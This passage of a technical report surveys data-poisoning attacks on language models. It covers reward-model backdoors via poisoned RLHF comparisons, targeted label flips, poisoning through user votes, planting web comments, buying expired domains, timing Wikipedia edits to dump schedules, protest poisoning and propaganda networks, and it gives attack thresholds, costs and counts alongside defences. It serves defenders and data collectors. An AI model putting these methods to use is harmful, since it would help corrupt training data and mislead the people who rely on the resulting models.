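Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They tested the chatbots on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the rate that had already reversed the reward model's preferences.

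The attacker has less control over this stage. She chose which answer won in the original comparisons, but now the chatbot writes the answers and she can't label them. If it almost never writes a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, the reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Only the prompts she contributed contain the trigger, which at a rate of 0.5% is one prompt in 200. Raising the rate helps her in two ways, because more prompts contain the trigger and the reward model scores harmful answers above harmless ones by a wider margin.

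PPO also holds the chatbot close to its starting point. Leaving out a term that preserves general language ability, training maximises

r(p, x) − β · KL,

where r(p, x) is the score of answer x to prompt p, and KL measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The constant β sets the price of moving. A reward model that prefers the harmful answer only slightly may offer too little to cover that price. This is a plausible reading of the formula, but Rando and Tramèr did not test it separately. They suggest a more general reason, which is that the method has to tolerate a lot of honest disagreement among raters and so tolerates some dishonesty too.

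A backdoor that survived PPO was more useful to the attacker because it also worked on subjects that appeared in none of the poisoned prompts. When the researchers trained chatbots on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, the behaviour did not spread to new prompts, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

Attacks can also succeed below the 5% threshold. A rate of 3% was enough when PPO training went through the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker. The same rate was enough when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, and the chatbot then misbehaved mainly on that subject.

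Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, so a backdoor has no second stage to get through. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on examining reward models from the inside, reports that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a harmful backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, a tenth of the share Rando and Tramèr needed. The two experiments differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if the second stage is the main obstacle.

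### Random flips weaken a reward model without showing in its accuracy

Raters also flip labels by accident. Wu (2026) measured the effect in *Aligning to Illusions* by flipping the labels of randomly chosen comparisons in a larger version of the same Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on data with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. Wu repeated each run three or five times and tested the models on 8,552 untouched comparisons.

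The average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that the gap halves at 16.3% flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy barely changed over the same range. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, and it dropped to the level of guessing only at 50%.

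The balance formula above explains most of this. Random flips move the two scores closer together but rarely change their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore accept a dataset in which a fifth of the labels are wrong.

The smaller gap matters once the developer uses the scores. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with the clean reward model. The more labels he had flipped, the less the selected answers improved on a random one, and at 50% they didn't improve on it at all. Yet each corrupted reward model's own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

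Statistical tests can detect even the 10% corruption, but they require either several reward models to compare or a reference known to be clean, and few developers have these. *Aligning to Illusions* also shows that raters can't be relied on to notice when somebody tampers with their labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked why they had chosen it. In 91% of these cases, the worker did not object. Some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Workers might do better if the page showed both answers instead of one.

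### Why chosen flips do more than random ones

Wu's reward model lost less than one point of accuracy when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Rando and Tramèr's reward model lost 31 points on prompts containing the attacker's trigger when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. Much of the difference comes from the trigger, because there are no honest labels on prompts that contain it to offset the attacker's. But an attacker can also gain a lot without a trigger by choosing which labels to flip.

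*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes label flips in a simplified version of DPO, where each answer is described by a fixed list of numerical features and training only adjusts how much weight each feature gets. Flipping a given label changes the push on the weights by the same amount and in the same direction at every stage of training. In the small example above, the honest label pushed the scores apart with a force of 0.12 and the flipped one pushed them together with a force of 0.88, a total difference of 1. The two forces add up to 1 whatever the gap between the scores, so the effect of the flip stays the same as training changes that gap.

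The attacker can therefore plan her flips in advance. Training comes to rest where all the pushes cancel. She decides which weights she wants the model to end up with and calculates the push g that the clean data would exert at that point. She then looks for a set of labels whose flips add up to −g. No answer's feature list has a length above 1, so one flip can shift the push by at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. Reaching the target exactly takes at least

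|g| / (2β)

flips. This is a minimum, and the true number may be far higher if the available flips point in unhelpful directions.

How much several flips achieve together depends on how well they line up. Yang and colleagues show that K flips can shift the push by no more than

B · √(K + μK(K − 1)),

where B is the largest shift from a single flip, and μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts in the dataset are aligned, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. With μ = 0, 100 flips can do at most 10 times as much as one. With μ = 1 they can do 100 times as much. An attacker who picks comparisons that all differ in the same respect, such as length or politeness, gets closer to the second case.

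Each random flip cancels an honest vote, so together the flips weaken whatever the honest majority was teaching the model, which produces the shrinking gap that Wu measured. Because the flips are random, their other effects point in different directions and largely cancel out. To teach the model something new, flips have to push in the same direction on a point where honest raters do not oppose them strongly.

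The experiments behind this theory are small. In one, Yang and colleagues chose 7 of 50 real comparisons, calculated what model would result from flipping them, and gave that model to two search methods as the target. Both methods found the same 7 labels, and the faster one took about a ten-thousandth of a second. A larger test used 10 flips among 401 comparisons. These results confirm that an attacker can find suitable flips quickly when a small set exists. They don't show whether a small set exists for a harmful target, because the researchers built each target from flips they had already picked.

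Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, tested a similar idea on full language models. They started from an existing attack called RLHFPoison, which flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot write longer answers, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. Such a set often exists when a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, because very different sets of flips can then have the same combined effect on training. On the 160,800 comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model. It needed 8% to 13% fewer on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and no fewer on one of 3,820.

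On the Anthropic data, the version that flipped fewer labels had a weaker effect. It made one small model's answers 27% longer than they would have been after clean training, compared with 55% for the original attack. Even with 30% fewer flips, an attacker would still have to flip about 5,600 labels in a dataset of that size. *SAFER* cites a 2024 paper by a different Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by flipping a much smaller share of the labels, only 0.3%.

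Findings conflict on which comparisons do the most damage when someone flips them. In the simplified model of Yang and colleagues, a flip has the most effect when the two answers have very different features. The same researchers use this result in a later paper on training methods that tolerate flipped labels, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). In Wu's experiment, by contrast, flipping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gap nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gap left it mostly intact. As described above, Rando and Tramèr found no consistent benefit in picking the clearest cases to flip.

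If Wu's result holds more widely, it is a problem for collectors, because honest raters also disagree most about close calls. A malicious rater who lies only about those would be hard to distinguish from honest raters. Wu notes that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the raters in the company's dataset only about 63% of the time.

### Poisoning through ordinary users' votes

These attacks don't require a paid rater if the developer also trains on votes from the public. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has an ordinary chatbot account and can only type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. She can't write the answers that enter the training data, so she has to get the chatbot to produce the false statement. She words her prompt so that the chatbot is about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, then votes for the false answers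 and against the true ones.

A malicious rater does best when the chatbot gives the false answer about half the time. If it never gave that answer, she would have nothing to vote for, and if it always did, her vote would hardly change anything. Requests that produce a roughly even split are easy to write. The three models the researchers tried gave the false answer 43%, 47% and 68% of the time.

The researchers then simulated the developer training a model on the votes. They mixed 200 poisoned votes with 1,800 from a public dataset, which stood in for other users' votes. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture using a method designed for single votes, and checked the main results on a second 7-billion-parameter model. After training, they asked the model questions without the special wording.

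When choosing between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded her requests. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also learned to prefer code that skips a standard security check, choosing it 53% of the time. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these tests.

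The attack on facts is weaker than these figures make it look. Most people ask a chatbot open questions, and when asked those, the model went back to its old answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of up to 5,000 votes were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 votes, half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of the answers. But with the original 200 poisoned votes, insecure code appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote when asked an open question.

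Hillel and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned beforehand. It had already seen plenty of insecure code, so training only had to make it more likely to write such code, whereas a false fact had to displace what pretraining had taught. For a developer who trains on user votes, bad habits are therefore a more immediate danger than false beliefs.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on the training method. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the invented animal with DPO, they measured an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the earlier results, but it is much smaller. The experiment still shows that the attack is not limited to one training method.

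### Number or share?

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The evidence is mixed on whether this also holds for preference data.

Rando and Tramèr think the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. In their run with two passes at a 3% poisoning rate, the chatbot was trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, against about 2,130 times in the single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. The lower share may not be the reason, because the reward model in the 3% run had also learned from fewer poisoned comparisons and favoured harmful answers less strongly. More importantly, the dataset was always the same size, so number and share rose together in every other run.

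A theoretical result also suggests that the share of invented comparisons in a dataset matters more than their number. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave exactly as she wants. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

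Hillel and colleagues, who did vary the amount of clean data, reach the opposite conclusion for user votes. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. They suggest that the clean votes had little effect because they concerned other subjects and so did not counteract the false claims.

That suggestion could reconcile most of these findings. The attacker in the theoretical work wants to control the model's behaviour on every prompt, so every honest comparison counteracts her poison, and she needs more of it as the honest data grow. The user spreading false news meets almost no opposition, because nobody else is voting on that news. By the same reasoning, the number of poisoned comparisons should determine how far a trigger corrupts a reward model, since no clean prompt contains the trigger.

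For PPO, it is less clear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. The chatbot has to learn an exception for triggered prompts while the rest of its training rewards harmless answers. If training on those other prompts keeps it from learning the exception, the share would matter. If it mainly needs enough chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it, the number would matter. Researchers could settle the question by keeping 2,130 poisoned comparisons and increasing the clean ones tenfold, but none of these papers describes such a test.

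A collector has reason to watch both the share and the number of labels that each rater contributes. A limit of 5% of labels per rater would allow one person about 8,000 in a dataset of 160,800, nearly 40 times the number that reversed the preferences of Rando and Tramèr's reward model. A limit on the number alone is unsafe in a small dataset, where a few hundred labels can be a majority on some subject.

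### What these attacks take for granted

Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels, that the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers, and that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot. The last assumption matters a great deal, because the trigger reaches PPO through the reused prompts. Rando and Tramèr also note that having different people write the prompts and rank the answers would make the process more robust. All three conditions held in the procedure Anthropic published with the dataset. Searching the data for harmful requests wouldn't expose the attacker, since developers ask raters to write such requests to teach the chatbot to refuse them.

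*LLM Hypnosis* assumes that the developer trains on votes without filtering them. The researchers could not test any protections commercial chatbots have, and they made the voting data themselves instead of collecting it from users. The poisoned share never fell below about 1%. A popular chatbot receives so many votes that one person's few hundred would make up much less than that. The attack might still work if its success depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share, but nobody has shown it at that scale. It also leaves a visible pattern, because one account has to send many oddly worded requests about the same subject and vote the same way each time.

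The attacks that need the fewest flips rely on the strongest assumptions about the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues assume she has access to the whole labelled dataset, and Yang and colleagues' calculations also depend on the features the model uses. In both cases she can flip any label. A rater who sees only her own assignments can do none of this, but an employee who can edit the database after the ratings come in could do much of it. Wu's experiment suggests that the raters would seldom notice the changes.

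## Choosing sources: open web, public participation or commissioned data

The source of training data largely determines who can poison it. Anyone can post in an open comment section, whereas commissioned demonstrations come only from people the collector has hired. Hiring contributors costs money, however, and narrows the range of subjects, languages and opinions in the data. Nobody could commission enough text for pretraining, so developers combine open and closed sources and try to limit what strangers can add to the open ones.

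### From open comments to commissioned work

Comment sections are the source most open to strangers, who can post under somebody else's article, sometimes without an account. The owner of the page may never read the post. However, comments give the collector free, informal writing on almost any subject.

Forums and wikis also let strangers write, but most have user accounts and edit histories, and volunteers remove bad contributions. This protects readers better than it protects training sets. A false edit that lasts an hour misleads few readers, but it stays in any copy somebody makes during that hour.

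A stranger can't change the articles on an ordinary website, but she can set up her own site. Many developers get pages from both kinds of site through Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages with each monthly release. No editor reviews new sites before the archive includes them.

A stranger who wants to poison a licensed archive, such as a newspaper's back issues, has to get text past the publisher's editors. The collector pays a fee and gets the subjects and opinions the editors chose. The licence may also cover reader comments and paid press releases, which the editors didn't write.

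Commissioned work gives the collector the most control and costs the most. If writers charge ten cents a word, ten thousand demonstrations of 200 words each would cost $200,000, which many companies could afford for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues pretrained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 200 billion words, which would cost about $20 billion at the same rate. A few hundred hired writers following the same instructions will also produce less varied text than millions of strangers.

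For a narrow purpose, a small edited source can be enough. In 2020, Nahian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour using Goofus and Gallant, a comic strip in an American children's magazine about one boy who behaves badly and another who behaves well. Outsiders can't add material to the strip, and its labels are reliable because readers always know which boy is which. But the strip reflects the manners that one magazine's editors wanted American children to learn, so a collector who relied on it alone would exclude nearly everyone else's opinions along with those of attackers.

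The open web is also becoming less varied as publishers block crawlers from their sites. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of Common Crawl text for state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. In English, outlets whose editorial line the government controls supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold. These figures use the 2025 classification of outlets for every year. Under the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

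State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so this shift hardly affects English text as a whole. It can matter a great deal in smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and government-controlled outlets supply more than half of those. Excluding the controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur text in the collection.

### How many planted comments reach a training set

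Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a web page would end up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13%.)

The first factor is the share of pages with comments. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To measure the other two factors without posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The program that strips menus and other clutter kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

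The filters kept 5.5% of the comments that reached them. Rules against repetition, strings of symbols and similar problems let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier accepted 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the simple backdoor described earlier. To get that many into the final corpus, an attacker would have to try

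250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

This makes the attack look more laborious than it is, because 96.6% of those pages have no comments and her software can skip them. If she posts only where she finds a comment section, she needs about

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

successful posts.

Getting those posts published may be harder than the estimate assumes. In another sample that Graf and colleagues examined, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. Live sites also have spam filters and moderators, which the researchers could not test on archived copies. No one has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, and the documents in the original experiment were far longer.

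Better writing doesn't seem to help the attacker. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. For the same reason, a collector can't rely on a general quality filter to remove planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments when extracting the text, or filtering them separately. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added user posts as riskier.

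### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Buying ads fails as a way to poison Common Crawl, even though one buyer's ads can appear on thousands of sites at once. A web page contains only an empty slot and a script that fetches the ad when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the script. Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl's archive.

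They then opened 10,000 of the pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Of the slots on those pages, 76% held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code. The study left out sponsored articles, which a crawler would presumably copy like any other text because publishers place them on the page themselves.

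Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them. Trigger phrases attached to harmful requests survived in 6.7%, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Statements that one company is better than its rival survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a useful defence against triggers made of odd strings but a weak one against false claims in ordinary prose.

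### How much of the effect is left after fine-tuning

The researchers tested whether such statements would change a model by pretraining models of several sizes on web text that included some favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model, in percentage points, first after pretraining and then after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. The percentages in the headings are the poisoned share of the pretraining tokens.

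| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the higher rate, fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since more poison left a smaller effect in the 709-million-parameter model. The trend is encouraging, but all these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend conflicts with the earlier results for poisoned agents.

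Shifting a preference this way takes far more than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate meant about 520,000 poisoned tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is more than 10,000 surviving comments. With the survival rates above, an attacker would have to publish about 260,000 comments.

### Expired domains and badly timed snapshots

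Someone who plants comments has to guess which pages a developer will use, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that don't require this.

One poisoning attack exploits the way researchers share large image collections. To avoid storage costs and legal trouble, they often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire after the list is published, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it.

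At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Older collections are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But compiling the list for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so even on the day of its release, anyone could have gained control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

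An attacker can succeed by poisoning a very small share of a dataset. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. With another set of 1,000 images, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They also bought some expired domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without returning any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

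Their other attack targets Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Making a copy took almost a day and followed a predictable order, so an outsider could usually tell to within half an hour when a given article would be copied. An edit made shortly before then could enter the copy even if a volunteer removed it minutes later.

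Carlini and colleagues used the timing of past copies and corrections to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. In practice, these are upper limits because Wikipedia restricts and bans accounts that edit on such a scale.

### The fixes and who adopted them

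Cryptographic hashes stop the attack through expired domains. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. The maintainer of a collection computes the hash of every image when compiling the list. The download tool later hashes each downloaded image and discards any whose hash doesn't match the original.

However, the tool also discards images that have merely been resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images five years after the original download. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can alter an image without changing that hash.

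Adoption has been partial. Six of the ten collections in the study added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three large collections released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes. Publishing hashes also doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but for each, the researchers found only one popular download script that checked them.

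For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place until the copying reached it, and volunteers need about 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. With the copying spread over 24 hours, this would protect about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. The researchers estimate that a one-day window would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute window.

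Both measures work less well for neglected articles and small languages, because corrections there take longer. An attacker with many accounts can keep restoring her edit, and neither measure helps against a falsehood that no volunteer notices. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to how it makes the copies. Collectors can get much of the benefit themselves by taking a month-old copy, comparing it with the newest one, and leaving out passages that editors have since removed.

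No such fix exists for the wider web, because Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare against. Carlini and colleagues mention accepting only material that appears on many sites, but an attacker could get round that by running many sites.

### Learned in training or found by searching

News reports about organised poisoning often confuse false search results with poisoned training data. A chatbot with live search looks up web pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. A false page can cause wrong answers within hours without changing the model, and the errors stop when the page disappears from the search results. Text in the training data changes the model itself, which usually takes months because the developer has to collect the data and train a new version.

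How soon a chatbot repeats a planted claim is therefore a good clue to whether the claim came from training data or a web search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who published an invented ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite Schneier's title, they had almost certainly found the page by searching rather than learned the claim in training.

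Someone collecting training data can mostly ignore false pages that only mislead live search. But if the data includes a chatbot's past answers, it may also include falsehoods that the chatbot picked up from the web.

### Poisoning as protest

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai write false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In its best-known success, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The posts dated his death to June 7, 2026, and Dellinger (2026) reported the error on June 25 in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. The article also notes that DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies. Those companies could hardly have trained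 and released new models in under three weeks, so this too was an effect of live search.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. That is reasonable for human readers, most of whom will get the joke, but it means collectors can't count on a forum's moderators to remove everything that would be harmful in a training set.

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, targets training data by giving website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's members are said to work for major American AI companies. He gives no evidence that the project has harmed a model, and says it is unclear how many sites will join and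 whether developers can filter the code out.

The organisers say they share the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that machine intelligence threatens humanity. They argue that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so sabotage is the only option left. Other people poison data because AI companies copied their writing or pictures without asking or paying, and some artists now use software that alters their images to spoil them for training. Website owners who mislead an uninvited crawler haven't broken an agreement, unlike a paid contributor who falsifies her work.

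Some people who share the protesters' complaints still criticize these methods. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that the motives need not be criminal but finds it hard to regard poisoning as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. Poisoning can also hurt people outside the dispute, for example if a model trained on faulty code puts the same faults into a hospital's software. Collectors have a practical reason to respect sites that refuse crawlers, since doing so removes one of the grievances and probably avoids some of the traps.

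### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, runs the largest known campaign. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, reports that the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently meant more for AI systems than for human readers. Hershkovitz (2026) reports in *Data Poisoning Primer* that some of the network's material has also reached Wikipedia's language editions.

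The network's pages have reached a source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found 37 articles from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that training data have already been compromised, but developers filter what they take from Common Crawl, and the lab could not check whether any model had learned from these pages. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

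Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. When the researchers gave the model the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in the training data. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta excluded those pages, because models seldom memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data.

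Chance also affects what a web crawl captures. A group of pro-Chinese websites used scripts to load its articles, so Common Crawl saved empty pages, as it does with advertisements. Press releases on the same sites were plain text, and the model could complete one almost word for word.

Most of the other evidence concerns chatbots' answers. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data, although the NewsGuard statement quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data". An audit in April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and found false claims in only 5% of 416 answers. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions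 and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but rejected it.

Later audits differ just as widely:

- Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports on a study of a different Russian outlet by the think tank Demos. Of the answers from five models, 16.6% served the outlet's purposes and 52% rejected its claims.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models with live search on subjects that mainstream news had hardly covered. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though often with a warning.
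- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Russian propaganda, even when the question came from a propaganda story.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. In the April 2025 audit, nearly all references to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. Searches on those subjects find little else. This shortage of other sources would also make poisoned training data more effective, since few accurate documents would contradict the false claims. But none of these audits separates what the models learned in training from what they found by searching, so it is still unknown whether the network has changed any model through its training data.

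Blocking known propaganda sites is cheap, and *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. But blocking may not be enough. When GDI blocked 191 sites from one model's searches, the sites almost disappeared from its results, but its answers did not clearly change. With the block, 10 of 34 answers agreed with the claim being tested, compared with 13 of 34 without it, too small a sample to tell whether the block had an effect. Even after blocking these sites, a collector may have almost nothing reliable on a neglected subject. Filling that gap means paying for local news archives or commissioning new text.

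### Matching the source to the purpose

Collectors should choose how open the sources for each training stage can be based on how much data that stage needs. Fine-tuning and preference datasets are small enough to commission, and a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples can do serious damage at these stages. Pretraining has to use the open web, so collectors should spend money on licensed or commissioned text where errors would be dangerous or honest text is scarce.

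| Source | Main risk | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comments | Strangers plant text on many pages at once | Remove comments when extracting text, or filter them separately | Less informal writing |
| Forums and wikis | A copy preserves false text that moderators later remove | Use an older copy and leave out passages since removed | Data some weeks old; unnoticed falsehoods remain |
| Scraped sites | Attackers build sites for crawlers to find | Block known networks; check sensitive and neglected subjects separately | Constant updating; heavy losses in small languages |
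| Lists of web addresses | New owners of expired domains replace the content | Check cryptographic hashes on download | Loss of harmlessly altered files, in one case most of the collection |
| Licensed archives | Paid or reader-written text; one publisher's point of view | License only edited sections, from several publishers | Fees; fewer subjects and voices |
| Commissioned work | A hired contributor submits poisoned work | Check identities and limit each person's share | Highest price per word; fewest contributors |

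## Admitting contributors: identity, screening and limits on influence

A limit of 50 submissions per contributor is in practice a limit per account. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to gain more influence than a single contributor should have. With 20 accounts, an attacker can submit 1,000 items under this limit, and each account will look like it belongs to a modest contributor.

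Other protections fail in the same way. A banned attacker can come back under a new name. If the collector asks three people to judge the same item, the attacker may be two of them. She can also build up good records on several accounts and misuse them one at a time. A collector therefore has to decide how hard it should be for one person to pass as two before setting any limit per person.

### What each kind of admission check buys

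| Admission rule | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost to the collector | Privacy and participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Almost nothing | Anyone, any number of times | None | No personal data; widest participation |
| Login by email or social media | Casual repeat visits | Accounts made by software or bought in bulk | Very low | Little personal data; some people leave at the login page |
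| Payment account | Many accounts paid into one bank account | People who borrow or rent accounts | Transaction fees | Financial details; excludes people without an account |
| Verified identity document | One person posing as many | Recruited accomplices; accounts sold after the check | A fee per person | Sensitive data that can leak; excludes people without papers |
| Signed contract | People unwilling to accept legal liability | Anyone who expects not to be caught | Legal and administrative work | Name and address on file; few volunteers |
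| Vetted employee | Most strangers | Employees who turn hostile, with much wider access | Salaries and background checks | Most intrusive; fewest and most similar people |

Stricter checks on contributors also change the data. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that people may use a chatbot differently once they are no longer anonymous. They also cite a finding that workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform rated machine-written text very differently than school teachers did. A collector can't learn what the public prefers from a dozen vetted employees.

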